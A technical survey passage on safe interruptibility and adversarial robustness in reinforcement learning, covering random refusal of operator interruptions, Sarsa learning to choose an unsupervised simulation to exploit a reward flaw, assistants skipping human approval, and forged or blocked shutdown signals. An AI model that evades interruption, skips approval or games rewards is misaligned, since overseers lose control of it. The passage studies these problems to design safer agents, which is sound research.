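Instead of setting a minimum reward, a designer can have the agent maximise its expected total reward plus its policy's entropy at each step. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this makes an agent robust to two classes of disturbance.

In one class, the adversary replaces the reward function r with another, r̃, after seeing the agent's policy. With a finite set of actions, it may choose any r̃ for which

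E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp( r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a) ) ] ≤ κ,

where κ is the adversary's budget and the expectation is over the states that the policy visits. The lowest total reward that the adversary can force is then the agent's maximum-entropy objective minus κ. (Eysenbach and Levine omit the κ, which does not affect which policy is best.) The policy that maximises the objective therefore also has the best worst case, whatever the budget.

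In one example, an agent chooses once between rewards of 2 and 1. A maximum-entropy agent takes the better action 73% of the time and earns 1.73 on average, while a deterministic agent always takes it and earns 2. An adversary with a budget of 1 can reduce the deterministic agent's reward to almost 1, but the maximum-entropy agent's only to 1.31.

In the other class, the adversary changes the transition probabilities from p to p̃, subject to

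E[ Σₜ log Σ p(s′ | sₜ, a)/p̃(s′ | sₜ, a) ] ≤ κ, where the inner sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.

This guarantee requires positive rewards and an agent trained on a more pessimistic reward, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the length of an episode. The agent's objective is then a lower bound on its performance under the worst permitted transitions. The budget κ is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy is robust to a larger class of changes. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute without a good model of the transitions, and that their class of permitted changes differs from those in most work on robust control.

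Neither class includes the attack on the three-state process, because the theorems assume that the agent sees the true state. Treating the false observation as a change in the transitions would not bring the attack into either class. The attack lowers the probability of observing z after taking a in y from 1 to 0, so the ratio p/p̃ is infinite and exceeds any budget.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole while an optimiser searched for the most harmful shift in the hole's position. Of the two policies compared, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. Both failed at larger shifts. In a puck-pushing task, only the agent trained with the largest weight on entropy coped with large disturbances.

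A navigation task comes closest to the problem of the cliff. The agent has to cross a plane with penalized regions near the start, and a new obstacle is added after training. The standard policy always hits the obstacle. With random noise added to its actions, it can get around the obstacle, but it also strays into the penalized regions. The maximum-entropy policy is nearly deterministic beside those regions and more random later, so it often gets around the obstacle without entering them. This works better than spreading random actions evenly, as long as the agent knows where it is. If a trap looks like the edge of a penalized region, the policy will be nearly deterministic there too, and the agent will rarely try the exit.

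## The operator's interruption as the way out

With ψ = 0.01 and fixed estimates, random escape from z leaves the agent's average at −29.2 per step, because the agent immediately returns to z. Escape helps only if the operator acts while the agent is in y.

In Åslund and colleagues' diagram, the operator's override in y is a third action, c, which earns 0. If c holds the agent in y, the agent earns 0 per step instead of −29.2. An operator who makes it take b in y does better, because the agent then alternates between y and x and earns 7.5 per step. But the agent has to obey almost every time, since ignoring an interruption usually means another 100 steps in z. It earns 7.3 per step if it ignores 0.01% of interruptions, breaks even at about 0.5%, and loses 4.8 per step at 1%. However, the standard theory of interruptible agents requires them to ignore some interruptions.

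### Overriding an agent without teaching it

Orseau and Armstrong start with the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing from those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

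Their solution leaves the robot's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy. The interruption operator turns any base policy π into an interruptible one:

INT(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s).

Here I(s), a number between 0 and 1, determines whether state s calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button. The agent must then follow the policy π_INT, and θₜ is the probability that it complies. θₜ is part of the agent's program and does not describe how often people press the button.

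Setting θₜ to 1 from the start would stop the agent from learning. If the operator always interrupts in some state and the agent always complies, it never tries any other action there, and infinite exploration fails. The agent must therefore refuse some interruptions at random, with probability 1 − θₜ, which falls to zero over time.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which the policy is still optimal in the limit, assuming no further interruptions occur. The policy is compared with the optimal policy from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. The strong version of the definition requires the difference in value between them to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time.

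An agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included can fail this test. In the two-state process from the background section, suppose the operator interrupts only in s₂ and forces action b there, which earns nothing. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2. Orseau and Armstrong show that with θ at 0.5 or more it is worth less than 1.75, while staying in s₁ by always taking b is worth 1.8. The exact value of always taking a is 2 − 2θ/3, so staying in s₁ is better once θ exceeds 0.3. The agent therefore never enters s₂, and the operator never interrupts it. If the interruptions stopped, the agent would still earn 1.8 instead of 2.

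Q-learning avoids this because it is off-policy. Its value estimate for a in s₁ converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 even if the operator forces b in s₂ almost every time. Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if it explores infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit. Sarsa is on-policy, so forced actions enter its updates. As θ approaches 1, its estimate for a in s₁ falls to 1.45, below the 1.8 for b, so it learns to avoid s₂. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, which draws the action for the update from the base policy even when the operator has forced a different one.

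In their preprint, Åslund and colleagues criticise this work for implicitly assuming that the operator can interrupt in any state. But the definition covers every function I, including functions that are zero in some states, and in the example just given the operator cannot interrupt in s₁. The older theory's actual gap is that it does not include false observations.

### Agents that seek out states without interruptions

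Langlois and Everitt extended the result for Q-learning to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified process as long as every action still occurs infinitely often in every state. They also corrected an earlier explanation that on-policy learners respond to interruptions and off-policy learners ignore them. Their "Virtual Sarsa" is on-policy but also ignores modifications, because it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does.

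Ordinary Sarsa has an "adversarial state incentive", a preference for states where overrides constrain it less. In one experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation. A supervisor watches only the real task. If the agent's policy would exploit a flaw in the reward during the simulated task, the supervisor aborts the real one and the agent loses 3 in reward. In all 100 training runs, Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw for a reward of 1 without interference. Q-learning chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw there and lost 3 each time. Q-learning is therefore safer than Sarsa when the operator cannot reach every state, since Sarsa may learn to stay where the operator cannot interrupt.

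However, Q-learning ignores a saboteur's interference just as it ignores an operator's. Suppose an adversary leaves the observations in the three-state process intact but forces action a on half of the agent's steps in z. Q-learning still values z as if its actions worked normally, so it keeps going there and loses 4.6 per step. Ordinary Sarsa would learn to go through x and earn 7.55. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that agents that ignore modifications do not learn to avoid physical damage.

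### Dropping the demand for optimality

Safe interruptibility in the original sense requires a policy that becomes optimal, which rules out permanent exploration. El Mhamdi and colleagues dropped this demand for a different reason. When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and most algorithms have no guarantee of reaching even an equilibrium. Their dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions:

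1. Some sequence θₜ rising to 1 lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next table of estimates does not depend on θ.

The second condition protects each step of learning from interruptions, but not the result. Interruptions may still make some states more common than others, which can tip the agents towards one equilibrium when several exist.

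Q-learning satisfies both conditions for a single agent, and for several agents that each observe everyone's actions. It fails when each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same number. The operator forces the first towards 0 and the second towards 1, and the second already prefers 1. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. It learns that 0 is a bad choice only because the operator keeps interrupting its partner. El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and by deleting those steps from their training data.

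A conference reviewer asked El Mhamdi and colleagues how their dynamic version of the condition relates to the original. Neither version implies the other. A Q-learner with ψ fixed at 0.01 can satisfy the dynamic version but never becomes optimal, so it fails the original. An agent that follows a known optimal policy satisfies the original, as Orseau and Armstrong prove, but it fails the first requirement of the dynamic version because it does not explore.

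### How quickly refusals can fall

Suppose the operator interrupts the agent at every visit to a state. The agent then takes a particular non-greedy action only if it refuses the interruption, with probability 1 − θ, and its base policy picks that action, with probability p. Infinite exploration requires the sum of (1 − θ)p over all visits to be infinite.

Orseau and Armstrong meet this condition by making both ε and the refusal probability fall as 1/√n. With two actions, p is then 1/(2√n) at the nth visit, and the product is 1/(2n). If refusals fell as 1/n instead, the product would be 1/(2n^1.5), which sums to only 1.3 over all visits, so the agent would eventually stop trying the action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether compliance could approach certainty faster without losing convergence.

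Åslund and colleagues prove that the refusal rate can fall as 1/n if the agent never stops exploring. If p always stays above some fixed positive p_min, the sum is still at least p_min(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. After 10,000 sightings, the agent refuses 0.01% of interruptions instead of 1%. In the infected three-state process, with the operator forcing b in y, the agent earns 7.3 per step at the lower refusal rate and loses 4.8 at the higher one.

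The theorem as stated requires only that no action ever has a probability of 0 or 1. That is too weak, because a probability of 1/(2√n) is never zero but still tends to zero as n grows. The probabilities must also stay away from zero in the limit, which the corollary for mellowmax ensures by keeping ω finite.

Permanent exploration is sufficient for refusals of 1/n, but not necessary. An agent with ε = 1/log n becomes greedy in the limit, and with refusals of 1/n it tries the inferior action with probability 1/(2n log n). These probabilities sum to infinity, though the sum grows extremely slowly. The agent can therefore comply faster and still be optimal in the limit.

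The next table compares the schedules in a two-action state where the operator always interrupts. All constants are 1, and ε is capped at 1.

| Exploration | Refusals | Refusal probability at n = 10,000 | Expected tries of the inferior action by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/√n | 1/√n | 1% | 4.9 |
| ψ = 0.01, constant | 1/√n | 1% | 2.0 |
| ε = 1/log n | 1/n | 0.01% | 1.9 |
| ψ = 0.01, constant | 1/n | 0.01% | 0.1 |

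In the last row, exploration is infinite in theory, but the expected number of tries reaches one only after about 10⁴³ sightings. Extra early exploration that fades like 1/√n would add at most 1.3 tries. A real operator interrupts less often than this, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that practical systems could therefore use faster schedules than the worst case allows.

With several agents, compliance has to improve more slowly, because some combinations of actions occur only if no agent complies and all of them explore at once. For m agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues let each agent's ε and refusal probability fall like one over the mth root of n. The product of these probabilities over all the agents is 1/n², which has a finite sum, so they should have used the 2mth root. At that rate, each of five agents would still refuse 40% of interruptions after 10,000 sightings.

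Orseau and Armstrong found a similar link between exploration and compliance for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The original agent starts a phase of exploration with probability 1/t at step t, and would have to refuse interruptions with probability 1/log(log t), which is 38% after a million steps. Raising the probability of exploration to about 1/√t let them lower the probability of refusal to 1/log t, or 7% after the same number of steps. This agent is safely interruptible only in the weak sense.

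### Virtuous safety

Åslund and colleagues combine their results in one definition. In the revised version in Åslund's thesis, a learner is virtuously safe if

1. its exploration parameter ψ settles at ψ∞;
2. it can spread its non-greedy actions more evenly, which is the thesis's notion of resilience;
3. in the limit, it avoids unsafe actions, or their probability can be made as small as desired;
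4. it is dynamically safely interruptible;
5. its estimates converge to the solution of the Bellman equation for its own exploration rule.

The last two theorems show how to build such a learner. Both require it to use Q-learning or Safe-Sarsa and to meet the classical conditions for convergence, which include storing Q-values in a table.

The first theorem is for designers who know their environment well. The agent uses rank-based exploration that, in the limit, bans enough of the lowest ranks to exclude every unsafe action. The other non-greedy ranks should be about equally likely. Since the banned ranks' probabilities go to zero, the agent needs the slower refusal schedule, 1/√n. It converges to the restricted optimum.

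The second theorem assumes less knowledge. The agent uses RRR-mellowmax, the rule that makes actions with low Q-values rare, with a small positive ω. Every action keeps some probability, so refusals can fall like 1/n. But there must always be at least two actions that are not unsafe, and the unsafe ones must have sufficiently negative rewards. In the three-state process, z has only two actions and one of them loses 30, so this theorem does not cover the example that motivates the design. The first theorem covers it if the designer bans the lower rank only in z.

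The definition does not require ψ∞ to be above zero. Read literally, it also admits an ordinary ε-greedy Q-learner that becomes greedy in the limit and uses Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, as long as its greedy action is never unsafe. The preprint's proposal was meant to replace this kind of agent.

None of the five conditions refers to traps or limits the time needed to leave one, even when ψ∞ is positive. A learner with ψ∞ = 0.000001 can meet the conditions, although it would need a million steps on average to leave z. Like the convergence theorem, both theorems assume that no infection occurs, so they guarantee nothing after one, not even that the agent will reach or obey the operator.

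The restriction to tables excludes the systems that most need protection. Åslund and colleagues observe that practical problems have too many states for a table and require neural networks. The weaknesses in these networks' perception are the reason for studying adversaries. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect networks to cause problems with interruptions too, because a network may overfit to the states the operator pushes the agent into. They suggest training the network more often on experience from long periods without interruptions.

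### When the signal itself is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the agent recognises an interruption in y. Åslund and colleagues actually treat y as two states that differ only in whether the operator has sent a signal. An infection can therefore disguise one as the other, or make z look like either, but the preprint has no calculations for these cases.

If y looks the same to the agent with or without a signal, the agent never notices the operator and still earns −29.2 per step. More exploration would take it to y more often, but the operator still could not stop it there.

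If the agent cannot tell y without a signal from y with one, the adversary can make it take c and stand still. The agent then moves only when it refuses the forged interruption. If it refuses with probability 1/√n after n sightings, the average wait after 10,000 sightings is 100 steps, but with probability 1/n the median wait is another 10,000 steps. Random refusals thus protect against forged interruptions, and permanent exploration lets the designer phase out this protection sooner.

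The worst disguise makes z look like y with a signal. Suppose c is also available in z and leaves the agent there with a loss. To escape, the agent has to refuse the interruption and explore with b on the same step. With ψ = 0.01 and an attack after 10,000 sightings, the median wait is about 8,100 steps if refusals fall like 1/√n, and about 10³⁴ steps if they fall like 1/n. The 1/n schedule, which makes a genuine operator most effective, therefore also lets a forger hold the agent almost permanently.

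Orseau and Armstrong mention in passing that the interruption signal could be a digitally signed message. A signature prevents forgery if the agent checks it reliably, but an adversary can still block the message. Åslund's thesis suggests a design that would help against blocking. The agent stops by itself at regular intervals, and the operator presses an "on-switch" if it is safe to continue. If the on-signal were signed, an adversary who blocked it could stop the agent but could not keep it running. The stop would depend on a clock rather than an observation, so it could also work in a state that the operator's signal cannot reach.

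The signal that El Mhamdi and colleagues use to delete interrupted steps is another vulnerability, because an adversary who forged it could choose which steps to delete. They warn that deleting every step that leads to a particular state would make the agents believe that they cannot reach it. In the infected three-state process, if the adversary marked every step in z as interrupted, an agent with this filter would learn nothing from its losses and could no longer escape by relearning.

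An interruptible agent also has no incentive to keep the channel to its operator working. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown, including interruptible ones, need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown or make sure they receive the right instructions. A Q-learner's estimates are the same with or without interruptions, so a broken receiver does not lower them.

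They propose a stronger standard with three conditions. Obedience means that the system shuts down whenever the human requests it. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping. Caution means that stopping does no harm on average. Together, these conditions guarantee that the system does not leave the human worse off on average. The attacks in this section break the first two. Blocking the signal breaks obedience, as does a state where the operator cannot interrupt. The music that makes a car's passenger less inclined to intervene breaks vigilance.

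Vigilance is also hard for an operator who sees less than the agent. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's approval. In one example, the assistant knows which version of an operating system a piece of code suits, and only the human knows which version is running. The assistant gets an average reward of 1 if it always waits for approval, but 1.75 if it runs one kind of code without asking and waits only with the other, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the assistant. This incentive to skip approval affects any agent that decides for itself whether to wait, but not one whose compliance is built in, as in Orseau and Armstrong's design.

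An infected MDP leaves the agent's program intact, but a more powerful adversary could rewrite it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program an attacker might install, whether the agent will ever resist correction. The proof reduces the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) to this question. The question becomes decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi gives a randomised test that runs in polynomial time.

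## Alternatives to random escape when observations are false

Every remedy so far restricts the agent to choosing its action from its current observation alone. Random actions and the operator's override both compensate for the agent's inability to tell whether it is in y or z. An agent can also deal with the false observation directly, either by learning an action that works in both states or by remembering how it reached its current state.

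### When two states look the same

Theorists studied this problem, which they call state aliasing, long before anyone added an adversary. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) examines how a learner designed for MDPs behaves when several states produce the same observation. In its example, two states look identical, and the correct action is A in the first and B in the second. The correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

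An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R forever. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted values are:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with the state visible | 10 |
| Alternate A and B without looking | at least 8 |
| Choose A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| Always the same action | at most −8 |

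The gaps grow in proportion to R, so if γ is above 0.5, a random policy without memory can outperform every deterministic policy without memory by an arbitrarily large amount. It can also underperform a policy that remembers its last action by an arbitrarily large amount.

An agent that is greedy in the limit ends up with a deterministic policy that has no memory. In an ordinary MDP, at least one such policy is optimal. But once two states look alike, there may be no good policy of this kind, which is the underlying reason a greedy agent fails after infection.

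The three-state process behaves in the same way if the adversary makes all three states look like y:

| Policy | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always a | −30 |
| Always b | −1 |
| a with probability 0.31, otherwise b | 2.64 |
| Alternate a and b | 7.55 or 8.05 |

The alternating agent ignores its observations, so false observations can't affect it. Wherever it starts, it soon settles into a round trip through x or through z. Even if it starts in z with action a, it loses 30 only once, because its next action is b.

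Aliasing also distorts what an agent learns. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that Q-learning still converges if the agent follows a fixed exploratory policy, but the estimates depend on that policy because each one averages over the states behind an observation, weighted by how often the agent is in them while exploring. Suppose z looks like y from the start and the agent explores uniformly at random. Half of the times it observes y, it is in z. Its estimate for b converges to 102, although no state in the process is worth more than 84.7, even to an agent that sees everything correctly. The estimate includes the reward of 16 for leaving z, but an agent that always takes b never returns to z to earn it again. In this case the agent still learns the right action, because it ranks b above a, whose estimate is 77.

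### An action that is safe in both states

In Åslund and colleagues' attack, the agent observes y in both states y and z, and b is a good action in both. Always taking b on seeing y therefore earns 7.55 per step with or without the attack. This policy earns 0.5 less per step than the best policy for the process without the attack, but it earns more overall if the process is infected for more than about 1.3% of the agent's running time.

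The policy also needs no randomness. If the agent may randomise its response to y, the best policy for the infected process takes a about 1.3% of the time and earns 7.553, which is only 0.003 more. The preprint's example is therefore a case of aliasing in which a deterministic policy without memory does almost as well as any random one. An agent that accounts for its own exploration learns this deterministic policy by itself once ψ exceeds 1/30.

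The weakness of the always-b policy is that the designer has to guess which false observation the agent will see in the trap. The next table compares it with the optimal policy and with a policy that takes b 65% of the time on seeing y. All three take a on seeing x and b on seeing z.

| Disguise | a on seeing y | b on seeing y | b 65% of the time on seeing y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 7.55 | 7.73 |
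| z looks like y | −30 | 7.55 | 4.45 |
| x looks like y | 8.05 | −1 | 4.45 |
| z looks like x | −30 | 7.55 | −30 |
| x looks like z | 8.05 | −1 | −1 |

The share of 65% gives the highest reward that the agent can guarantee if it knows that either x or z, but not both, may look like y. Before the attack, this policy gives up only 0.32 reward per step, even though it usually takes the worse action in y, because the two actions there are almost equally good. To protect itself against the last two disguises, the agent would also have to randomise when it sees x or z, where the wrong action loses a lot of reward.

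### One step of memory

An agent that remembers its last action and the reward it received does not need to look at all. In the three-state process, these two facts identify the current state:

| Last action | Reward | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| a | +15 | y |
| a | +0.1 | z |
| a | −30 | z |
| b | −1 | x |
| b | +0.1 | x |
| b | +16 | y |

When the agent takes a in y and earns 0.1, it must be in z, whatever its sensor shows. It then takes b, earns 16 and continues to earn 8.05 per step. It loses nothing before or after the attack, whatever false observations it receives.

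A Q-learner, which needs no model of the process, could use its last action and reward as its state instead of the observation. These two determine the true state, so the classical convergence theorem still applies, and the infection does not affect what the agent learns or does. Its exploration can then fade to zero. In the preprint's motivating example, one step of memory removes the conflict between optimality in the limit and escape.

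Few real processes reveal their state so completely. The general method is to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a state estimator that uses Bayes' rule to compute the new belief from the old one, the last action and the current observation. The main objection at the time was the amount of computation required. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan complained that such methods usually assume a known number of states and can turn a finite problem into a search over a continuous space of beliefs. Williams and Singh (1998) called memory-based methods "notoriously expensive".

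Policies without memory are also hard to optimize. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The 1996 survey reports that the best random memoryless policy is just as hard to find. In its example, an agent that seems to be in a hallway should go east with probability of about 0.6 and west otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) gives a tractable algorithm for learning random policies, but it guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

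### Can an agent trust its beliefs under attack?

Åslund and colleagues leave out beliefs because, in the worst case, the agent could not trust them. That case is more severe than an infected MDP, which corrupts only the observations. In an infected MDP, the agent still knows its past actions and rewards, which are enough in the three-state process. An adversary who could also rewrite the agent's memory would defeat the preprint's learners too, since they store their Q-values in a table.

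Their objection is stronger when transitions are uncertain, because the agent then has to weigh its sensor against its memory. Suppose that action a fails in y 1% of the time, so that the agent earns 0.1 but stays in y. If the agent takes a, earns 0.1 and sees y again, either the action failed, or it worked and the sensor is showing z as y. If the designer assigned probability δ to this sensor error, the odds of z against y are 0.99δ to 0.01. For δ = 0.001, the agent assigns a 9% probability to being in z.

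That is enough for the agent to leave. With γ = 0.9, wrongly taking a in z lowers the discounted return by 38.5, while wrongly taking b in y lowers it by only 0.9, so the agent should take b once its belief in z exceeds about 2.3%. It will do so at the first false observation if δ is at least about 1 in 4,200. Before the attack, the agent loses little return, since it also takes b after a genuine failure but loses only 0.9 each time, about once every 200 steps.

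If the designer sets δ to zero, the agent is certain that the action failed. It takes action a again and loses 30, which is impossible in y under its model. Treating the sensor as infallible, as an MDP does, is therefore dangerous, but a small allowance for error is enough in this example. In a process with noisier transitions and rewards, an adversary who knows how the agent updates its beliefs could do more damage by showing it a sequence of mutually consistent false observations, though how much more is an open question. Åslund and colleagues list attacks on beliefs and policies that use more history as future work, and they would like to make agents with recurrent neural networks virtuously safe.

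### Why there may be no best policy under attack

The standard framework for agents without memory is the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues, in which an adversary shows the agent the most harmful permitted substitute for each state. For a fixed policy, the worst case is easy to calculate because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the states it may show and its reward is the negative of the agent's. This MDP has an optimal policy, so every agent has a strongest adversary.

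The designer's problem is harder. An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every state, each against its own strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist, even among random ones. In their three-state example, action 2 earns 1 in the first state, action 1 earns 1 in each of the other two, and the adversary may show any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the values under attack are:

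| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A value of 100 from state 2 requires a reward at every step. The agent can guarantee this only by taking action 1 whatever it observes, but then it never leaves state 1 if it starts there. So no policy can achieve both a value of 100 from state 2 and a value of 50 from state 1.

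The difficulty comes from aliasing, and Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had already found it without an adversary. If two states look the same but one needs action A and the other needs action B, improving the value of one lowers the value of the other. They recommended ranking policies by average reward per step, a single number that does not depend on where the agent starts, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy.

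Zhang and colleagues instead bound how much an attack can cost a given policy. The largest loss in value from any state is at most α times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in a state and in one of its permitted substitutes. (They measure this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the policy never takes the same action in both.) The constant is

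α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward.

In the three-state process with γ = 0.9, α is 5,460. No policy can lose more than about 385 there, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities differ by less than 7%. The bound still suggests a way to train an agent, by penalising it for responding differently to states that an adversary could interchange. If y and z are interchangeable, the penalty favours the same action in both, and the best such action is b, so a strong enough penalty would lead to the always-b policy.

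On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Under attack, an ordinary deep Q-network's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the best and worst possible scores, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. A version trained with the penalty still scored 21 in Pong under attack. In Freeway it scored 30 with or without the attack, so robustness lowered its unattacked score by four points. Adding attacked observations to the training data was mostly ineffective. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later proposed training the agent and the adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns.

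### When the optimal policy is already robust

The optimal policy needs no changes to withstand the adversary if every state has the same optimal action as all the states the adversary may show in its place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, call this the consistency assumption of policy. The agent then takes an optimal action whatever it observes, so the attack doesn't reduce its return. Since no policy can do better under attack than the optimal policy does without one, the optimal policy is also the best under attack, whichever state the agent starts in.

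In the three-state process, the optimal action is a in x and y, and b in z. The assumption holds if the adversary can swap only x and y, but fails if z can look like either of them. The assumption therefore excludes the attack in the preprint.

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks. An imperceptible change to an image may confuse a neural network, but it seldom changes which action is best. They prove that exceptions occur only near states where two actions tie for best or where the optimal values jump. For perturbations of size ε in d dimensions, they estimate the volume of these regions at around ε^d. This estimate is too low if the best action changes along a boundary. In a plane divided by a line, the affected strip has an area proportional to ε, not ε². An agent may also visit these regions often even if their volume is small. A car may spend much of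 its time near the edge of its lane, and an optimal agent in the three-state process spends half its time in z.

Even if the optimal policy is usually robust, ordinary agents are easy to attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Deep Q-learning keeps the average error small, but a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few states. Suppose the states form a line from 0 to 1 and the network chooses the wrong action in ten intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.1 apart. It is wrong in only 0.1% of states and performs almost perfectly without an attack. But an adversary who can shift an observation by 0.05 can move the observation of any state into one of these intervals.

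They prove that this can happen for any average error above zero, however small, and that keeping the largest error small prevents it in their example. They therefore train their agent, CAR-DQN, on an approximation of the largest error. The problem does not arise for the tables in the classical theorems, because every entry converges and so the largest error goes to zero. Under the consistency assumption, a tabular Q-learner with fading exploration therefore becomes both optimal and robust.

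### Why the conflict returns in training

Agents that use neural networks have no such guarantee of reaching the optimal policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. It compares standard training, which maximises ordinary reward, with adversarial training, which maximises reward against the strongest adversary. In the paper's model, the adversary can only substitute observations that leave the optimal action unchanged, so both kinds of training have the same best policy.

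Neither standard training nor adversarial training is certain to find a policy that is both robust and high in reward. Both converge to stationary policies, where the gradient is zero and no small change appears to improve the policy. In practice, standard training tends to find policies that earn high rewards but are fragile, while adversarial training tends to find robust policies that earn much less.

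A strong adversary barely reduces the value of a robust policy but greatly reduces that of a fragile one. If the route from a mediocre robust policy to a better one passes through fragile policies, the value under attack drops sharply along the way and adversarial training stops. Li, Lv and colleagues call such stopping points "sticky". In a process with only two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a sticky point with a low value. They also prove that the set of robust policies can consist of two regions joined at a single policy, which makes it hard to get from one region to the other. As in the task with branches S and E, the learner is stuck at a policy rather than in a bad state.

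Their remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker adversary during training. This adversary looks for the substitute observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than the one that minimises the agent's reward. This fills in some of the valleys without changing the best policy. The full method also gives some weight to ordinary reward.

They tested it on four simulated robots, training 17 agents with each method and reporting the median. The next table shows the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

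| Robot | Standard | Adversarial | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training reduced the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. BARPO recovered nearly all of the lost return and did better under attack on every robot. Its worst-case return was also 4% to 154% higher than that of the best of the three earlier robust methods in the comparison.

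Part of the improvement comes from the weight on ordinary reward. When Li, Lv and colleagues added the same term to adversarial training, its return without an attack matched or slightly exceeded BARPO's on three of the four robots. The weaker adversary mattered more under attack. BARPO's worst-case return exceeded that of the modified adversarial training by 193% on HalfCheetah and 138% on Ant, but by only 19% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d.

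BARPO narrows the gap between theory and practice. A policy that was optimal and robust in the theory's sense would lose nothing to a permitted attack, but BARPO's agents still lose between 34% and 64% of their return in the worst case. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the experiments limit the size of the attacks but do not require them to leave the optimal action unchanged.

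## The price of staying alert when rewards change or are falsified

The three-state example traps only agents of a certain kind, and one step of memory is enough to escape it. For a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, theorists have proved a conflict that no agent can avoid, whatever it remembers and however it learns. The problem is named after a row of slot machines. In each round, the agent chooses one of K arms and receives a random reward from it, but never sees what the other arms would have given. There are no states, so a choice has no effect on later rounds.

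If the arms never change, the agent can find the best one while rarely playing the others. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), plays the arm with the highest plausible mean, calculated as the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent plays it more often. UCB plays each inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds, so its regret also grows like log T, which is the best possible rate.

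### What low regret costs after a change

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this efficiency makes an agent slow to notice changes. They consider an inferior arm that becomes the best one for a single stretch of rounds and then reverts. Let R be the agent's expected regret over T rounds if nothing changes. Let R′ be its expected regret if the arm does improve, at a random time, with regret measured against the best arm in each round. Then

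R′ ≥ c · T/R,

where c depends on the reward distributions but not on T. If R grows like log T, then R′ grows at least like T/log T. Since R and R′ cannot both be smaller than √(cT), no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √T. For a million rounds, T/log T is about 72,000 and √T is 1,000. The result also covers policies that choose at random.

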